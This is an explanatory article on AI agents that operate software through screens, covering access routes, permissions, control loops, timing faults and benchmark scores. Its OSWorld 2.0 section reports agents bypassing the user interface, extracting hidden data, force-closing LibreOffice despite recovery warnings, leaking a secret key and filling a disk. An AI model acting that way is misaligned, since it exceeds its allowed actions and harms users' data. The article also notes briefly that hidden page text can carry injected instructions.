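# AI agents that use software through its screen instead of an API: reliability, permissions and security

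## What it means to use software through its screen

A computer-use agent is a language-model system that operates software as a person does, by reading what is on the screen and sending mouse clicks and keystrokes. The software's makers don't have to do anything to support it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, March 2026) describes agents that work "through computer interfaces originally designed for humans" and gives scheduling, browsing and document editing as typical jobs. A browser agent is a computer-use agent that works inside a web browser, often one where the user has already logged in. Between late 2024 and late 2026, such systems went from research previews to features of ordinary paid subscriptions.

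Much software can also accept commands from another program through an API, without any screen. Whether an agent uses the screen or the API strongly affects what it can get wrong and how much authority it has while it works. Buying a kettle from an online shop shows the difference.

### Buying a kettle by clicks and by code

The familiar way to use software is through its graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and text fields on the screen. Someone buying a kettle online, for example, opens the shop's site, types "kettle" into the search box, picks one from the results, adds it to the basket, checks the delivery address and presses "Pay now". A computer-use agent follows the same steps, and it has to look at the screen again as it goes to find the next thing to click.

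An application programming interface (API) is a set of documented commands through which one program asks another for data or actions. If the shop offers one for ordering, the whole purchase can fit in a single message, something like this:

`create_order(product="KT-1702", quantity=1, address="home", payment="card-1")`

The shop's server bypasses the web page and returns either an order number and a delivery date or a code meaning that the kettle is out of stock.

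Software can also be used through the command line, a window in which the user types commands and reads the results as text. Few shops have one, though it could accept a line such as `shop order KT-1702`. Operating systems and programmers' tools do have command lines, and many agents use them. *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts agents by these three routes. According to the paper, APIs behave predictably, but an agent can do only what the available commands cover. The command line offers far more ready-made functions, with the risk that an attacker inserts a command. Through the GUI, an agent can use almost any application, but it works slowly and makes more mistakes.

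However the order is placed, the shop has to know whose card to charge. On the website, the buyer logs in, which starts a session. A session is the logged-in state of a browser or app, during which the site treats every request as the user's. The browser usually stores a small piece of data called a cookie and sends it with each request as proof. Whoever operates that browser can order the kettle, but can also change the delivery address, read five years of past orders or close the account.

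A program that uses an API can instead carry a scoped token, a credential that permits only named actions. A token for this errand might only let the program place orders. If the buyer stops trusting the program, she can cancel the token without changing her password. Gong and colleagues object to agents having roughly the same permissions as their users because this breaks the principle of least privilege, an old rule in computer security that a program should have only the rights its task needs.

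The shop's terms of service, the contract that a site sets for anyone who uses it, apply to all of this. They may forbid automated purchases or allow them only through the API. The shop can enforce such a rule on its API by refusing to issue a token, but on its website it first has to detect that the clicks come from a program. Amazon and Perplexity, the company behind the Comet browser, are in dispute over how far a shop may then go in blocking an agent that its own customer sent.

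### What the API supplies besides convenience

An online shop's API checks much of what a program sends it. Each input has a type, so the server rejects an order whose quantity is "one or two". A failed order produces an error message in a fixed form, which the calling program can be written to handle. On the screen, the same failure might appear as red text, a greyed-out button or a pop-up, and sometimes nothing appears at all.

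Most public APIs also have rate limits, which cap the number of requests a program may send in a given period. These protect the shop from overload and give programmers a known limit to work within. The shop's records can also show that a particular shopping app placed an order for a particular customer, whereas a purchase by a browser agent may look like any other visit by that customer. If an app's orders go wrong, the shop can block that app without blocking the customers who use it.

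Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that because a typed call names an operation and its arguments, the service can authenticate the caller, check the request, record it and return a structured answer. Rules are harder to enforce when an agent performs the same operation through a GUI, because the meaning of a click depends on the window layout, the timing, the active field and any notifications on screen at that moment. For example, if a cookie banner appears just before the agent clicks "Add to basket", the click may land on "Accept all" instead.

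Structured access, such as an API, doesn't guarantee that an action is correct. An agent can order the wrong kettle with valid arguments, and a series of permitted calls can produce a result that nobody would have approved. A scoped token limits the damage an agent can do, but it doesn't ensure that the agent orders the kettle the customer wanted.

### Why there is often no API to call

A program may still need to click because the API often does not exist or doesn't cover the task. Zhu and Cai observe that many consequential applications have incomplete or inaccessible APIs, and that screen control is attractive because it works with old and proprietary software without a custom-built link. Gong and colleagues also point to legacy applications that have neither an API nor a command line. If the kettle shop's warehouse runs on an inventory program from 2003 whose vendor has since closed,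 an agent may be able to use it only through its windows.

Cost keeps companies from building other APIs. Once outside programs depend on `create_order`, the shop cannot rename a field without breaking them. It also has to document the command, secure it, keep old versions running and answer programmers' questions. Redesigning the website, by contrast, confuses human customers for a few seconds. The expense of an API is hard to justify for a small shop if only a handful of its customers would use one.

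Some companies could offer a public API but prefer not to. Customers who browse a shop's website see adverts, recommendations and the shop's own-brand products at the top of the results, while an order placed through an API skips all of these. A public API would also make it easy for rivals to track prices. Many of these shops already have a private API, which their phone apps use to exchange data with their servers.

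These reasons don't count equally in an argument about access. An agent that helps a clerk use a twenty-year-old stock program doesn't threaten anyone's revenue, but one that lets a shopper skip a shop's adverts does. The shop may have left out the API specifically to prevent that.

Agent makers treat the screen partly as a fallback. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser* (2026) lists, among the new browser's uses, working through a portal that has no "connector" (a ready-made link to another service). OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* similarly recommends plugins where a dedicated integration exists and Chrome where the task needs the user's logged-in browser. Zhu and Cai also recommend trying structured calls first, provided the same policy checks cover both routes. Otherwise, an agent refused by the API could take the same action through the website.

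### Scrapers, scripts, screen readers and tool calls

Several older kinds of software read screens or click on them. A web scraper downloads pages and extracts data from them. For example, it might record the price of every kettle in an online shop each night. It typically follows rules that a programmer wrote for one page layout, and it collects information but doesn't buy anything.

Scripted office automation, which the industry calls robotic process automation, is more similar to a computer-use agent. Sager and colleagues describe it as software robots that follow scripts to automate predefined workflows. A script might open an invoice, copy the number, switch to the accounts program and paste it in, many times a day. It is fast and repeatable, but it can fail if someone moves a button. A computer-use agent receives a goal in ordinary language and chooses each step from what the screen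 currently shows, so it may find the button in its new place, but it may also do something that no script would have done.

Screen readers speak the contents of a screen aloud for blind and partially sighted people. They rely on the accessibility tree, a structured list of on-screen elements that software exposes for such tools. Many agents read the same list, but a person using a screen reader makes every decision themselves.

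An agent that calls tools is also a language model directing a task, but it chooses from a list of functions, such as `create_order`, and fills in the arguments. It doesn't need to see a page. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects AI applications to such tools.

Tool calls and screen use have become harder to tell apart. OpenAI's developer guide describes two main ways for a model to operate an interface. The model can return individual clicks and keystrokes for the developer's software to carry out, or it can write a short script that performs several of them at once. OpenAI recommends the script for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Sager and colleagues count agents that write scripts as computer-use agents, which is reasonable because the script still operates the interface that people use.

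WebMCP, a proposed web standard, combines features of screen use and API use. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that a website can offer the agent its own tools, such as one that updates a shopping cart, and ChatGPT can call them instead of relying only on clicks. But the tools still work from the open page and the user's signed-in session. The agent would add the kettle to the basket through a typed tool call, with no scoped token to limit what else it could do on the site.

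Researchers also disagree about what counts as a computer-use agent. Gong and colleagues include agents that use APIs or the command line, so a success rate or an attack rate reported for computer-use agents may come from a system that never uses the screen.

### From scripts to subscriptions

Programs that replay recorded clicks are decades old. Researchers later tried to build software that could learn to use other programs through the screen. Sager and colleagues cite work from 2009 among the early examples and say this research relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. A set of small artificial web tasks from 2017 let researchers train and compare such systems. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the field turned to agents built on large language models, which come with general knowledge of what a checkout page or a settings menu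 is for.

Two tests from this period became standard references. WebArena (2023) tested agents on working replicas of several kinds of website, including an online shop, and checked whether each task ended in the right state. OSWorld (2024) did the same for 369 tasks in real desktop applications. According to Zhu and Cai, the best agents in the original studies finished at most about one task in seven, while people finished more than seven in ten.

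Anthropic released computer use as a public beta in October 2024, warning that the feature was experimental and could misread screens. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with a research preview of its Computer-Using Agent, which worked through screen, mouse and keyboard. Zhu and Cai point out that OpenAI, in its safety documentation, judged the agent not yet reliable enough to automate operating systems and recommended human oversight.

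OpenAI next gave its agent a browser of its own, ChatGPT Atlas, which it launched in October 2025 as a challenger to Google's Chrome. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* announced that Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026 and that its agent functions were moving into ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding product. Moon (2026) reported in *ChatGPT can now look at your Chrome tabs to do tasks* that OpenAI updated its Chrome extension in October 2026. The extension can fill in forms, send messages and download files in the user's own tabs, and is available on every ChatGPT plan, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*.

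By the start of December 2026, all the large American developers of these models had released something similar. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes three versions, one for desktop applications, one for a browser inside the ChatGPT app and one for the user's regular Chrome. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* describes an extension for all paid plans, which the company warns "is still risky" even with its safety classifiers. Microsoft sells developers a tool that runs managed browsers and lets a human watch and take control. Muralidharan (2026) announced its general availability on 19 October in *Browser automation tool in Microsoft Foundry is now GA*. Google came to the desktop later, when it added computer use to its Gemini app for the Mac, as Deutscher (2026) reported on 19 November in *Google adds computer use capabilities to Gemini’s Mac app*. According to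 The News International's *Google adds AI-powered computer use to Gemini app on macOS*, the initial release was limited to paying users in the United States, in English only.

Companies have also introduced "personal agents", which keep working while the user is away. Geo News' *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet to take on OpenAI's Dots, Meta's Muse* (2026) dates Meta's Muse to September, OpenAI's Dots to some weeks later and Anthropic's Claude Duet to 21 October. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), Duet is so far a research preview, available by waitlist to subscribers of two paid plans in the United States. Screen use is only part of what it does. It works in the apps that the user has connected and, according to ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026), uses a browser on its own cloud computer for sites that have no connector.

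For the user, the most important difference among these products may be whose session the agent works in. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the built-in browser keeps its own state, separate from Chrome. Anthropic likewise keeps the user's tabs and logins out of the Cowork browser unless the user chooses to share them. In a separate browser, the agent isn't signed in to the kettle shop's site until the user signs in there. In the user's own Chrome, the agent may start with access to the shop account, the email account and the company's sales records.

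## How an agent turns a screenshot into clicks and keystrokes

A language model takes in text and images and produces text. It cannot move a mouse, so every computer-use agent includes a second program, often called a harness, that connects the model to the computer. The harness captures the screen, sends the picture to the model and turns the model's reply into mouse and keyboard input. It repeats this cycle, starting with a new screenshot, until the model's reply indicates that the task is finished or the harness reaches its step limit.

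### The control loop

Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, propose that the same agents could also control robots. They write the loop as two equations (slightly simplified here). The first gives the agent's choice of action:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid q, h_t)$$

Here $q$ is the task and $h_t$ is the history, meaning every observation and action so far, up to the current observation $o_t$. The policy $\pi$ is the model's rule for choosing an action. It gives each possible action a probability, and the agent draws one action, $a_t$, from that distribution, so two runs that start from the same screen can go differently. The second equation describes the software, $S$:

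$$(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) = S(s_t, a_t)$$

The software takes the action, moves from state $s_t$ to a new state $s_{t+1}$ and displays a new observation $o_{t+1}$.

The state is everything true of the software at a given moment, and an observation is the part of it that reaches the agent. Sager and colleagues give the example of a screenshot that shows the application in front, when the full state would include every process running on the computer. The agent chooses its action using only $q$ and $h_t$, without direct access to $s_t$.

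Suppose the task is "Order the KT-1702 kettle to my home address if it costs £40 or less". The loop might run like this:

1. The first screenshot, $o_0$, shows the shop's home page. The model replies with a click on the search box at (405, 157), a position in pixels from the top left corner.
2. In $o_1$ there is a cursor in the box. The model types "kettle" and presses Enter.
3. $o_2$ shows a page of results, and the model clicks on the picture of the KT-1702.
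4. $o_3$ is the product page, with a price of £36. That is within the limit, so the model clicks "Add to basket".
5. In $o_4$ the number on the basket icon has gone from 0 to 1. The model clicks "Checkout".
6. $o_5$ shows the home address and a total of £36. The model clicks "Pay now", and $o_6$ shows an order number.

The history matters even in a purchase this short. Sager and colleagues point out that an agent buying several items has to remember which ones are already in its basket, because the latest screen might not show them. But screenshots take up a lot of the model's input, so most harnesses shorten the history. Aggarwal and Welleck's agent keeps all the text of the interaction but deletes the ten oldest screenshots whenever it has accumulated twenty. Other agents keep a list of past actions and delete all the old screenshots. Sager and colleagues think this works for current tests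 but loses information that longer tasks need, such as a price the agent saw on a page it has left.

The harness also has to keep the browser running between steps. OpenAI warns developers that the browser's state is separate from the state of the conversation with the model. A developer can resume the conversation the next day, but that won't restore a closed browser session or log the user in again.

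### Pixels, accessibility trees and page code

The observation doesn't have to be a picture. Agents use three main kinds, sometimes in combination.

| Observation | What it shows | What it hides | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot (pixels) | The screen as a person would see it, in almost any application | Anything off the screen or behind another window | Large images, and the model has to work out where to click |
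| Accessibility tree | The name, type and condition of each element, such as a greyed-out button labelled "Pay now" | Most of the visual layout, and any element the developer didn't label | Less text than page code, but quality varies between applications |
| Page code (HTML) | The structure of a web page, including links and internal identifiers | How the page looks once the browser has drawn it | Very long text, which developers usually have to trim |

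Language models learn from a great deal of HTML during training, so page code was a natural choice for early agents. Of the 87 agents that Sager and colleagues reviewed, from papers published between 2018 and 2024, 35 relied on text alone. By 2024, screenshots had become the most common input. Desktop software was one obstacle to relying on text. Web pages and Android apps describe their elements fairly consistently because most developers use standard frameworks, but the equivalent descriptions in Windows are often incomplete, especially for older programs.

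Sager and colleagues recommend screenshots for general-purpose agents. They suspect that agents trained on text learn shortcuts, such as expecting the search box to have the identifier "search", and fail on sites that name it something else. Their evidence comes from two tests. On MiniWoB++, a set of small artificial web tasks with unusually tidy code, one agent that used both text and images lost 75% of its performance when researchers removed the text. On Mind2Web, which uses realistic websites, text-based agents succeeded on fewer than 10% of tasks, while agents that used images reached up to 38%. The agents ran on different models, though, so images may not explain the whole gap.

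The survey found no proof that giving the model both kinds of observation helped much on the tests of the time, and the extra material can distract the model. Page code may also contain text that never appears on the screen, which gives attackers somewhere to hide instructions. OpenAI currently offers developers one toolset that works through screenshots and mouse input, and another that returns the page's text with a list of labelled controls.

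### From numbered boxes to coordinates

Grounding is the step that turns an intended action, such as clicking "Add to basket", into an exact place on the screen, such as (812, 455). An agent that has the page code or an accessibility tree can name the button and let the browser find it. When the agent works from a screenshot, it needs coordinates, which early vision models were bad at producing.

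One solution was set-of-mark prompting, introduced in 2023, in which the harness draws a numbered box around every clickable element in the screenshot before sending it to the model. The model outputs a box number, such as 14, and the harness looks up that box's location. Sager and colleagues call this the most successful of the grounding methods for vision models that they discuss, but it requires a list of clickable elements. The harness can get the list from the page code or accessibility tree, but any gaps in those sources carry over to the list. It can also use another model to detect buttons in the image, though such models were often imprecise.

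Developers also split the work between two models. A planner decides what to do and describes the target in words, such as "the Add to basket button beside the KT-1702". A separate grounding model takes the description and the screenshot and returns the target's coordinates.

Aggarwal and Welleck report that a single model can now do the whole job by writing the coordinates as ordinary text. Sager and colleagues had expected this and described numbered overlays as a temporary workaround for models without enough training in predicting coordinates. However, *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) still included a two-model agent, with a separate planner and grounder, in its tests.

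According to Aggarwal and Welleck, the change came from training, first on grounding data and then in reinforcement-learning environments. Each example of grounding data pairs a screenshot with the labelled position of an item in it. These examples are easy to produce because the software already stores the position of everything it draws. A program can open a shop's page, take a screenshot and record the rectangle that each button occupies, such as "Add to basket", so nobody has to mark the buttons by hand.

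A reinforcement-learning environment trains the model on whole tasks. It consists of working software, a task, a starting state and an automatic check of the result. Training rewards the attempts that pass the check. If the environment were a copy of the kettle shop, the check might be whether the order database contains one KT-1702. Automated pipelines made it possible to generate many such tasks and checks. This kind of training can teach a model to recover from a wrong page, which labelled screenshots alone don't cover. Aggarwal and Welleck use this history to argue that robotics should follow the same path. Their account is plausible, but they don't measure how much each kind of training contributed to the improvement.

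### Single inputs, batches and scripts

The model must also reply in a format that the harness can act on. The simplest format is one input per reply. OpenAI's computer tool lets the model request a click, double click, drag, mouse movement, scroll, key press, typed text, pause or new screenshot. When the model sends inputs one at a time, it can check each result before continuing, but it has to run again for each one.

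A batch puts several inputs in one model reply. To search for a kettle, the model could return a click on the search box, the word "kettle" and the Enter key together. The harness performs them in order and then sends back one screenshot. Aggarwal and Welleck allow up to 16 inputs in a batch. Batching reduces the number of model calls, but if the first click misses the search box, the agent types "kettle" into whatever has the cursor and can detect the mistake only after the batch ends.

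The model can also write a script that drives the interface. On a desktop, it might use PyAutoGUI, a Python library for controlling the mouse and keyboard:

```python
pyautogui.click(405, 157)
pyautogui.write("kettle")
pyautogui.press("enter")
```

These three lines do the same thing as the batch, but a script can also contain loops and conditions. It could page through the results until the KT-1702 appears, or stop if the total is above £40, without calling the model again each time. In a browser, a script can use a library such as Playwright to select a button by its label, so an agent that writes code doesn't have to rely on coordinates.

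OpenAI recommends scripts for GPT-6 Astra, but under its sample instructions the model should inspect a screenshot before acting and check the screen after a short group of actions. The developer must run the code in an isolated browser or desktop and enforce the limits on what it may do.

Older research doesn't settle whether code is inherently a better format. Sager and colleagues cite studies in which GPT-3 hallucinated less when it wrote simple code than when it named actions in text, but a later study suggested that this advantage disappeared with GPT-4. The code in those comparisons had no loops or conditions. If scripts help a current model, this is more likely because it can express more in one reply and needs fewer replies.

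### Clicking on the wrong thing

A model may misunderstand the page and choose the wrong item, or choose the right one but click in the wrong place. Even correct coordinates can fail if the harness has resized the screenshot. Suppose it shrinks a screen 2,880 pixels wide to 1,440 before sending it to the model. A button at (700, 400) in the smaller image is at (1400, 800) on the screen, so the harness has to double the coordinates before it clicks. OpenAI advises developers to send screenshots at their original resolution or convert the coordinates.

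The harness can also refuse a click that falls outside the intended target. One of OpenAI's sample programs asks the model to open the details of a parcel pickup. The program permits a left click only inside the rectangle of the control that opens them, and it rechecks the rectangle just before clicking in case the page has moved. This works because the programmer knew in advance which control the task needed, but someone building a general shopping agent can't list every correct button on every site.

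### When the page changes before the click

Real pages keep loading adverts and updating prices while the model considers $o_t$. The equations for the loop treat the software as if it stayed in state $s_t$ during that time, and Sager and colleagues found that research on these agents commonly makes the same assumption.

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured the time between screenshot and action on ten tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. Ten tasks on one virtual machine are a small sample, and other models may be faster, but the gap cannot be shorter than the time the model takes to answer.

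A lot can happen to a web page in six seconds. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, show an example from the Forbes home page, where an advert appears shortly after the page has loaded and covers part of the area that a reader would click. An agent that chose its click from the earlier screenshot hits the advert. Jiang and colleagues treat this as a case of an old software fault called "time of check to time of use", in which a program checks something and then acts after it has changed. They write the condition as

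$$\mathrm{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_u)$$

where $s_c$ is the state of the page when the agent captured it, $s_u$ is its state when the action arrives, and $\mathrm{Bind}$ gives the element or value that the action refers to in each. Operating systems can often prevent the fault by checking and acting in a single operation. A browser has no standard way for an outside program to freeze a page while it thinks.

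Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites. Every agent failed on at least one kind of change. When the layout moved, agents that clicked on coordinates did badly, while those that named an element often still reached it. If the element was gone, their action usually failed without affecting anything else. But naming an element didn't protect agents from changes in what it meant. If the kettle's price rises from £36 to £45 after the screenshot, an agent can click the correct "Pay now" button and still pay the wrong price. Agents also failed when login codes expired before they could submit them.

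Chen and Wang examined where in this interval an action goes wrong. An agent can miss a message that disappears before the next screenshot, use an old screenshot when a newer one is available, choose a correct click that becomes wrong before it reaches the application, or act too late. To separate these effects from the difficulty of the task, they ran agents on tasks in which the screen changed but the chance to respond stayed open, and again with the chance expiring as it would in real use. One agent's success rate fell from 96% when the chance stayed open to 29% when it expired.

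A faster model would help with some of these failures, but updating the click position can help too. In one task, the agent had to click on a moving balloon. At higher balloon speeds, it always missed when it aimed at the balloon's original position. When the harness replaced that position with the latest one just before the click, the agent always hit, although the model took just as long to answer. Chen and Wang designed their tasks to change during the agent's response, so the percentages don't measure how often an ordinary shop page would cause these failures.

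Jiang and colleagues propose a check just before each action. Their program records changes to the page's code and layout while the model processes the screenshot. If any relevant change occurs before the model responds, the program cancels the action and alerts the user. This cuts the time in which the page can change undetected from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. The likely drawback is that a page that updates often could trigger the check repeatedly over changes unrelated to the agent's task.

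### What the screenshot leaves out

An agent can also go wrong on a page that doesn't change, because the information it needs isn't on the screen. The basket might already contain a toaster from last week. The delivery address might be below the visible part of the page, and the shop's server might have sold the last KT-1702 a minute ago. Each of these facts is part of the state $s_t$ but missing from the screenshot.

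An agent that captures the screen only after its own actions also misses any notification that appears and disappears between captures. *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (2026) introduced a desktop test covering four common kinds of changing process, in which agents observe only part of what happens, and found that current agents still struggle.

An agent can look for hidden state before it acts. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, argue that an agent should treat what it believes about a system as a guess and test it with quick, harmless actions before taking one that matters. The kettle buyer's agent could open the basket and scroll through the whole checkout page before clicking "Pay now". This would add a few steps to the purchase but reveal the toaster.

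### Finding out whether the click worked

After the agent clicks "Pay now" to buy a kettle, the bank may take several seconds to approve the card. If the harness captures the screen after two seconds, the screenshot may still show the page with the button. The model can't tell whether the click missed or the payment is in progress. It might buy a second kettle by clicking again, or leave the buyer without one by giving up.

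How long an agent should wait after an action is mostly guesswork. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, found that the official agent scripts for OSWorld pause for 0 to 10 seconds. After a short pause, the next screenshot may show a half-loaded page, while a long pause wastes time and may miss a brief message such as "Added to basket". Waiting until the screen stops changing isn't reliable either, because a page can pause in the middle of loading.

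Su and colleagues built NightWatch, a small model that continuously monitors the screen and estimates when the screen is ready. It can also stop the main model's reasoning if a dialog box appears, or cancel a click if its target has disappeared. On 100 OSWorld tasks, NightWatch reduced the time spent outside the main model's reasoning by 33%, while the success rate stayed about the same (68.0% with NightWatch, 66.3% without). On 49 web tasks with changing pages, it raised the success rate from 39.5% to 44.2%.

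A clear confirmation on the screen helps only if the model uses it. Wang and colleagues describe "feedback blindness", the tendency of language models to repeat their earlier plan without taking the latest result into account. They suggest that the harness should make the model acknowledge the last result before it plans the next action.

Developers can similarly misread the model's output. In OpenAI's computer tool, the status "completed" on a requested action means the model has finished writing the request, but the harness may not have clicked anything yet. OpenAI also tells developers to check the outcome, since the model's final answer may be wrong. The parcel-pickup program inspects the page and reports an error if the details are still closed, regardless of the model's final answer. A kettle-buying agent could check the customer's order history for exactly one KT-1702.

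## How reliably agents complete tasks on screen

A customer can check their order history to see whether an agent's kettle purchase went through. Before handing an agent a year of shopping, they need to know how often such purchases go wrong. Published success rates help, but researchers use "reliability" for at least four different measurements, and an agent can do well on one and badly on another.

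### Four ways to count success

Most headline scores are task success rates, the share of tasks in a test set that the agent completes when it tries each one once. A checker inspects the final state to decide whether the agent passed. For the kettle task, it might look for an order for one KT-1702, sent to the home address, at £40 or less.

Researchers can also run each task several times and count only the tasks that the agent completes every time. This is a harder test, since the same errand may work on Monday and fail on Tuesday. Suppose there are $N$ tasks and the agent completes task $i$ with probability $p_i$. Its expected score on one attempt, $R_1$, and its expected score for succeeding on all of $k$ separate attempts, $R_k$, are

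$$R_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \qquad\qquad R_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{\,k}$$

Two agents can both complete 80% of tasks on one attempt but differ widely when they must complete each task five times in a row. If agent A always completes the same 80 tasks out of 100 and never completes the other 20, it still scores 80%. If agent B has an 80% chance of completing any task on each attempt, it scores only about 33% ($0.8^5$). Agent A's user can learn which tasks to do herself, but agent B's user can't fully rely on it for any task.

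A partial score gives credit for progress. An agent asked to buy a kettle might earn three points out of four for finding it, putting it in the basket and filling in the address, even if it never pays. Developers can use the score to see where the agent stopped, but the purchase is still incomplete.

Finally, an agent can complete a task but cause damage in the process. It might order the right kettle but also buy a toaster left in the basket from last week. A test that checks only for the kettle order would count this run as a success.

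### OSWorld from 12% to 86%

OSWorld, a set of 369 desktop tasks from 2024, has one of the longest public records of agent scores. According to Zhu and Cai, the best agent in the original study scored below 12.2%, while people scored 72.4%. The corresponding figures for WebArena were 14.41% for the best agent and 78.24% for people.

A corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, followed in July 2025. Digitalic's *GPT-5.4 supera l'uomo nei task desktop* reports that the new version fixed more than 300 problems in the instructions and checkers. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, shows that scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent scored about 31% in July 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 62.9% that October. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed the human figure in March 2026 with 75%, according to Digitalic. By August, Anthropic's Claude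 Fable 5 had 86.0% and Claude Opus 5 had 83.4%. An agent that also runs code has the highest score on the full list, 90.2%.

These results don't show that agents now do office work better than people, because the human figure dates from before the 300 corrections and a typical OSWorld task takes a person only about two minutes.

Scores also depend on test conditions. In the official results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% in those results but 78.4% in a Google comparison cited in The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*. That six-point difference is larger than many of the gaps between rival models on the leaderboard.

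Most leaderboard entries rest on a single run, so they don't measure consistency. An exception is Agent S3, an agent framework from the company Simular, which averaged 62.6% over ten runs with GPT-5. Its total score varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, but its results on many individual tasks must have varied. When it made ten attempts at each task and chose one to submit, its score rose to 69.9%, and choosing can help only on tasks where some attempts succeed and others fail. The share of tasks it would complete in all ten attempts is therefore below 62.6%, though the leaderboard doesn't report that share.

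Scores that require success on every attempt are more common for agents that don't work through a screen. Zhu and Cai cite τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that call tools, in which systems that sometimes completed a task were much less reliable over repeated trials. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) cites OpenAI's claim that, in a test on spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Screen agents need the same kind of test, because a user who delegates a weekly order needs it placed correctly every week.

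### Tasks that take a person an hour or more

By 2026, the strongest agents had little room left to improve their scores on the OSWorld test. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab, introduced 108 longer tasks from everyday and professional work. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as in the original test. Agents averaged more than 250 steps per task, compared with about 30 in the original.

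In one task, the agent has to file an expenses claim. It must read the claims guide, take the right amounts from a messy set of receipts, match them to bank charges and find the employee's details in an earlier report. Partway through, a new email changes what the claim should contain. The agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user. Another language model plays the user, using a fixed set of facts.

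The checker compares the final state with an average of about 27 checkpoints per task. An agent gets full completion only if it satisfies all of them, and the partial score reflects how many it satisfied. The main results, with a limit of 500 steps, include the following:

| Agent | Full completion | Partial score | Steps per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched actions | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 | $72.40 |
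| Claude Opus 4.7, batched actions | 18.2% | 48.9% | 161 | $33.60 |
| GPT-5.5, batched actions | 13.0% | 49.5% | 95 | $25.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, single actions | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 | $76.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, single actions | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | $35.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single actions | 8.3% | 41.5% | 253 | $22.30 |

The top two rows differ by only two or three of the 108 tasks, so their order could easily change in another run. The gap between partial score and full completion is far larger. Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied more than half of the checkpoints on average but finished about a fifth of the tasks. Each attempt cost $72.40, or roughly $350 per finished task.

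Agents also completed a smaller share of longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model finished more than 10% of the tasks that take a person 137 to 163 minutes, and none of the models in this comparison finished any longer task.

### What goes wrong in a long task

Agents in OSWorld 2.0 seldom failed because they couldn't click or write code. They did worst when they had to work out something the instructions didn't state, keep track of many items, reconcile conflicting records or notice a change. The researchers labelled each run by whether the agent reached a given difficulty and, if so, whether it failed because of it, since a low score alone could have come from an unrelated mistake earlier in the task.

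In a purchasing task, a new rule arrived by team chat while the agent was busy with something else, and a later message changed the budget and the list of permitted suppliers. Agents kept following the outdated rules. In another task, a student needed a visa form, but some of the financial evidence for it was missing. Weaker agents submitted the form incomplete, although they could have asked the student for the evidence.

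Agents also lost facts they had already found. In the expenses task, Claude Opus 4.7 gathered much of the evidence but submitted a claim with errors in details such as the daily allowance and the attachments. These agents often kept such facts only in their shortened reasoning history, where a person would probably have kept notes.

Few of the models looked for their own mistakes. Recovery and repair together took up less than 7% of any model's activity. The completion rates show that the models had many errors to repair, so they either didn't notice them or noticed them and went on.

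Some tasks are hard for agents even though they are short. Of the tasks that take a person under half an hour, only 11.1% met the researchers' threshold for being easy for agents, and 44.4% were hard. Some of these required closing a moving pop-up or checking an edited video by eye, which is difficult for an agent that sees only occasional screenshots.

The researchers also checked a subset of tasks for side effects. One agent uploaded a software project to GitLab, a code-hosting service, with a secret key in one of the files. Another noticed that only about 398 MB of disk space was left but still downloaded 372 MB of audio, which filled the disk. No attacker was involved in either case.

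Agents also took shortcuts when they got stuck. In about 33% of 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the agent bypassed the interface that the user would see, and in about 14% it extracted hidden data from an application. One agent repeatedly shut down LibreOffice, an office program, and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. Some of these shortcuts may be harmless, but checking only the finished file doesn't show whether a shortcut destroyed the user's unsaved work.

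### Why 72.6% is not a completion rate

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Steel.dev's public leaderboard lists Astra's figure as a partial score, so the closest earlier comparison is Claude Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8%, not the 20.6% reported when the benchmark was released.

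Even that comparison is imprecise. Steel.dev notes that OpenAI reported Astra's result itself, and that the result comes from the offline subset of a later release, in a simulation of response times. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, avoids part of the problem by charting only full completion.

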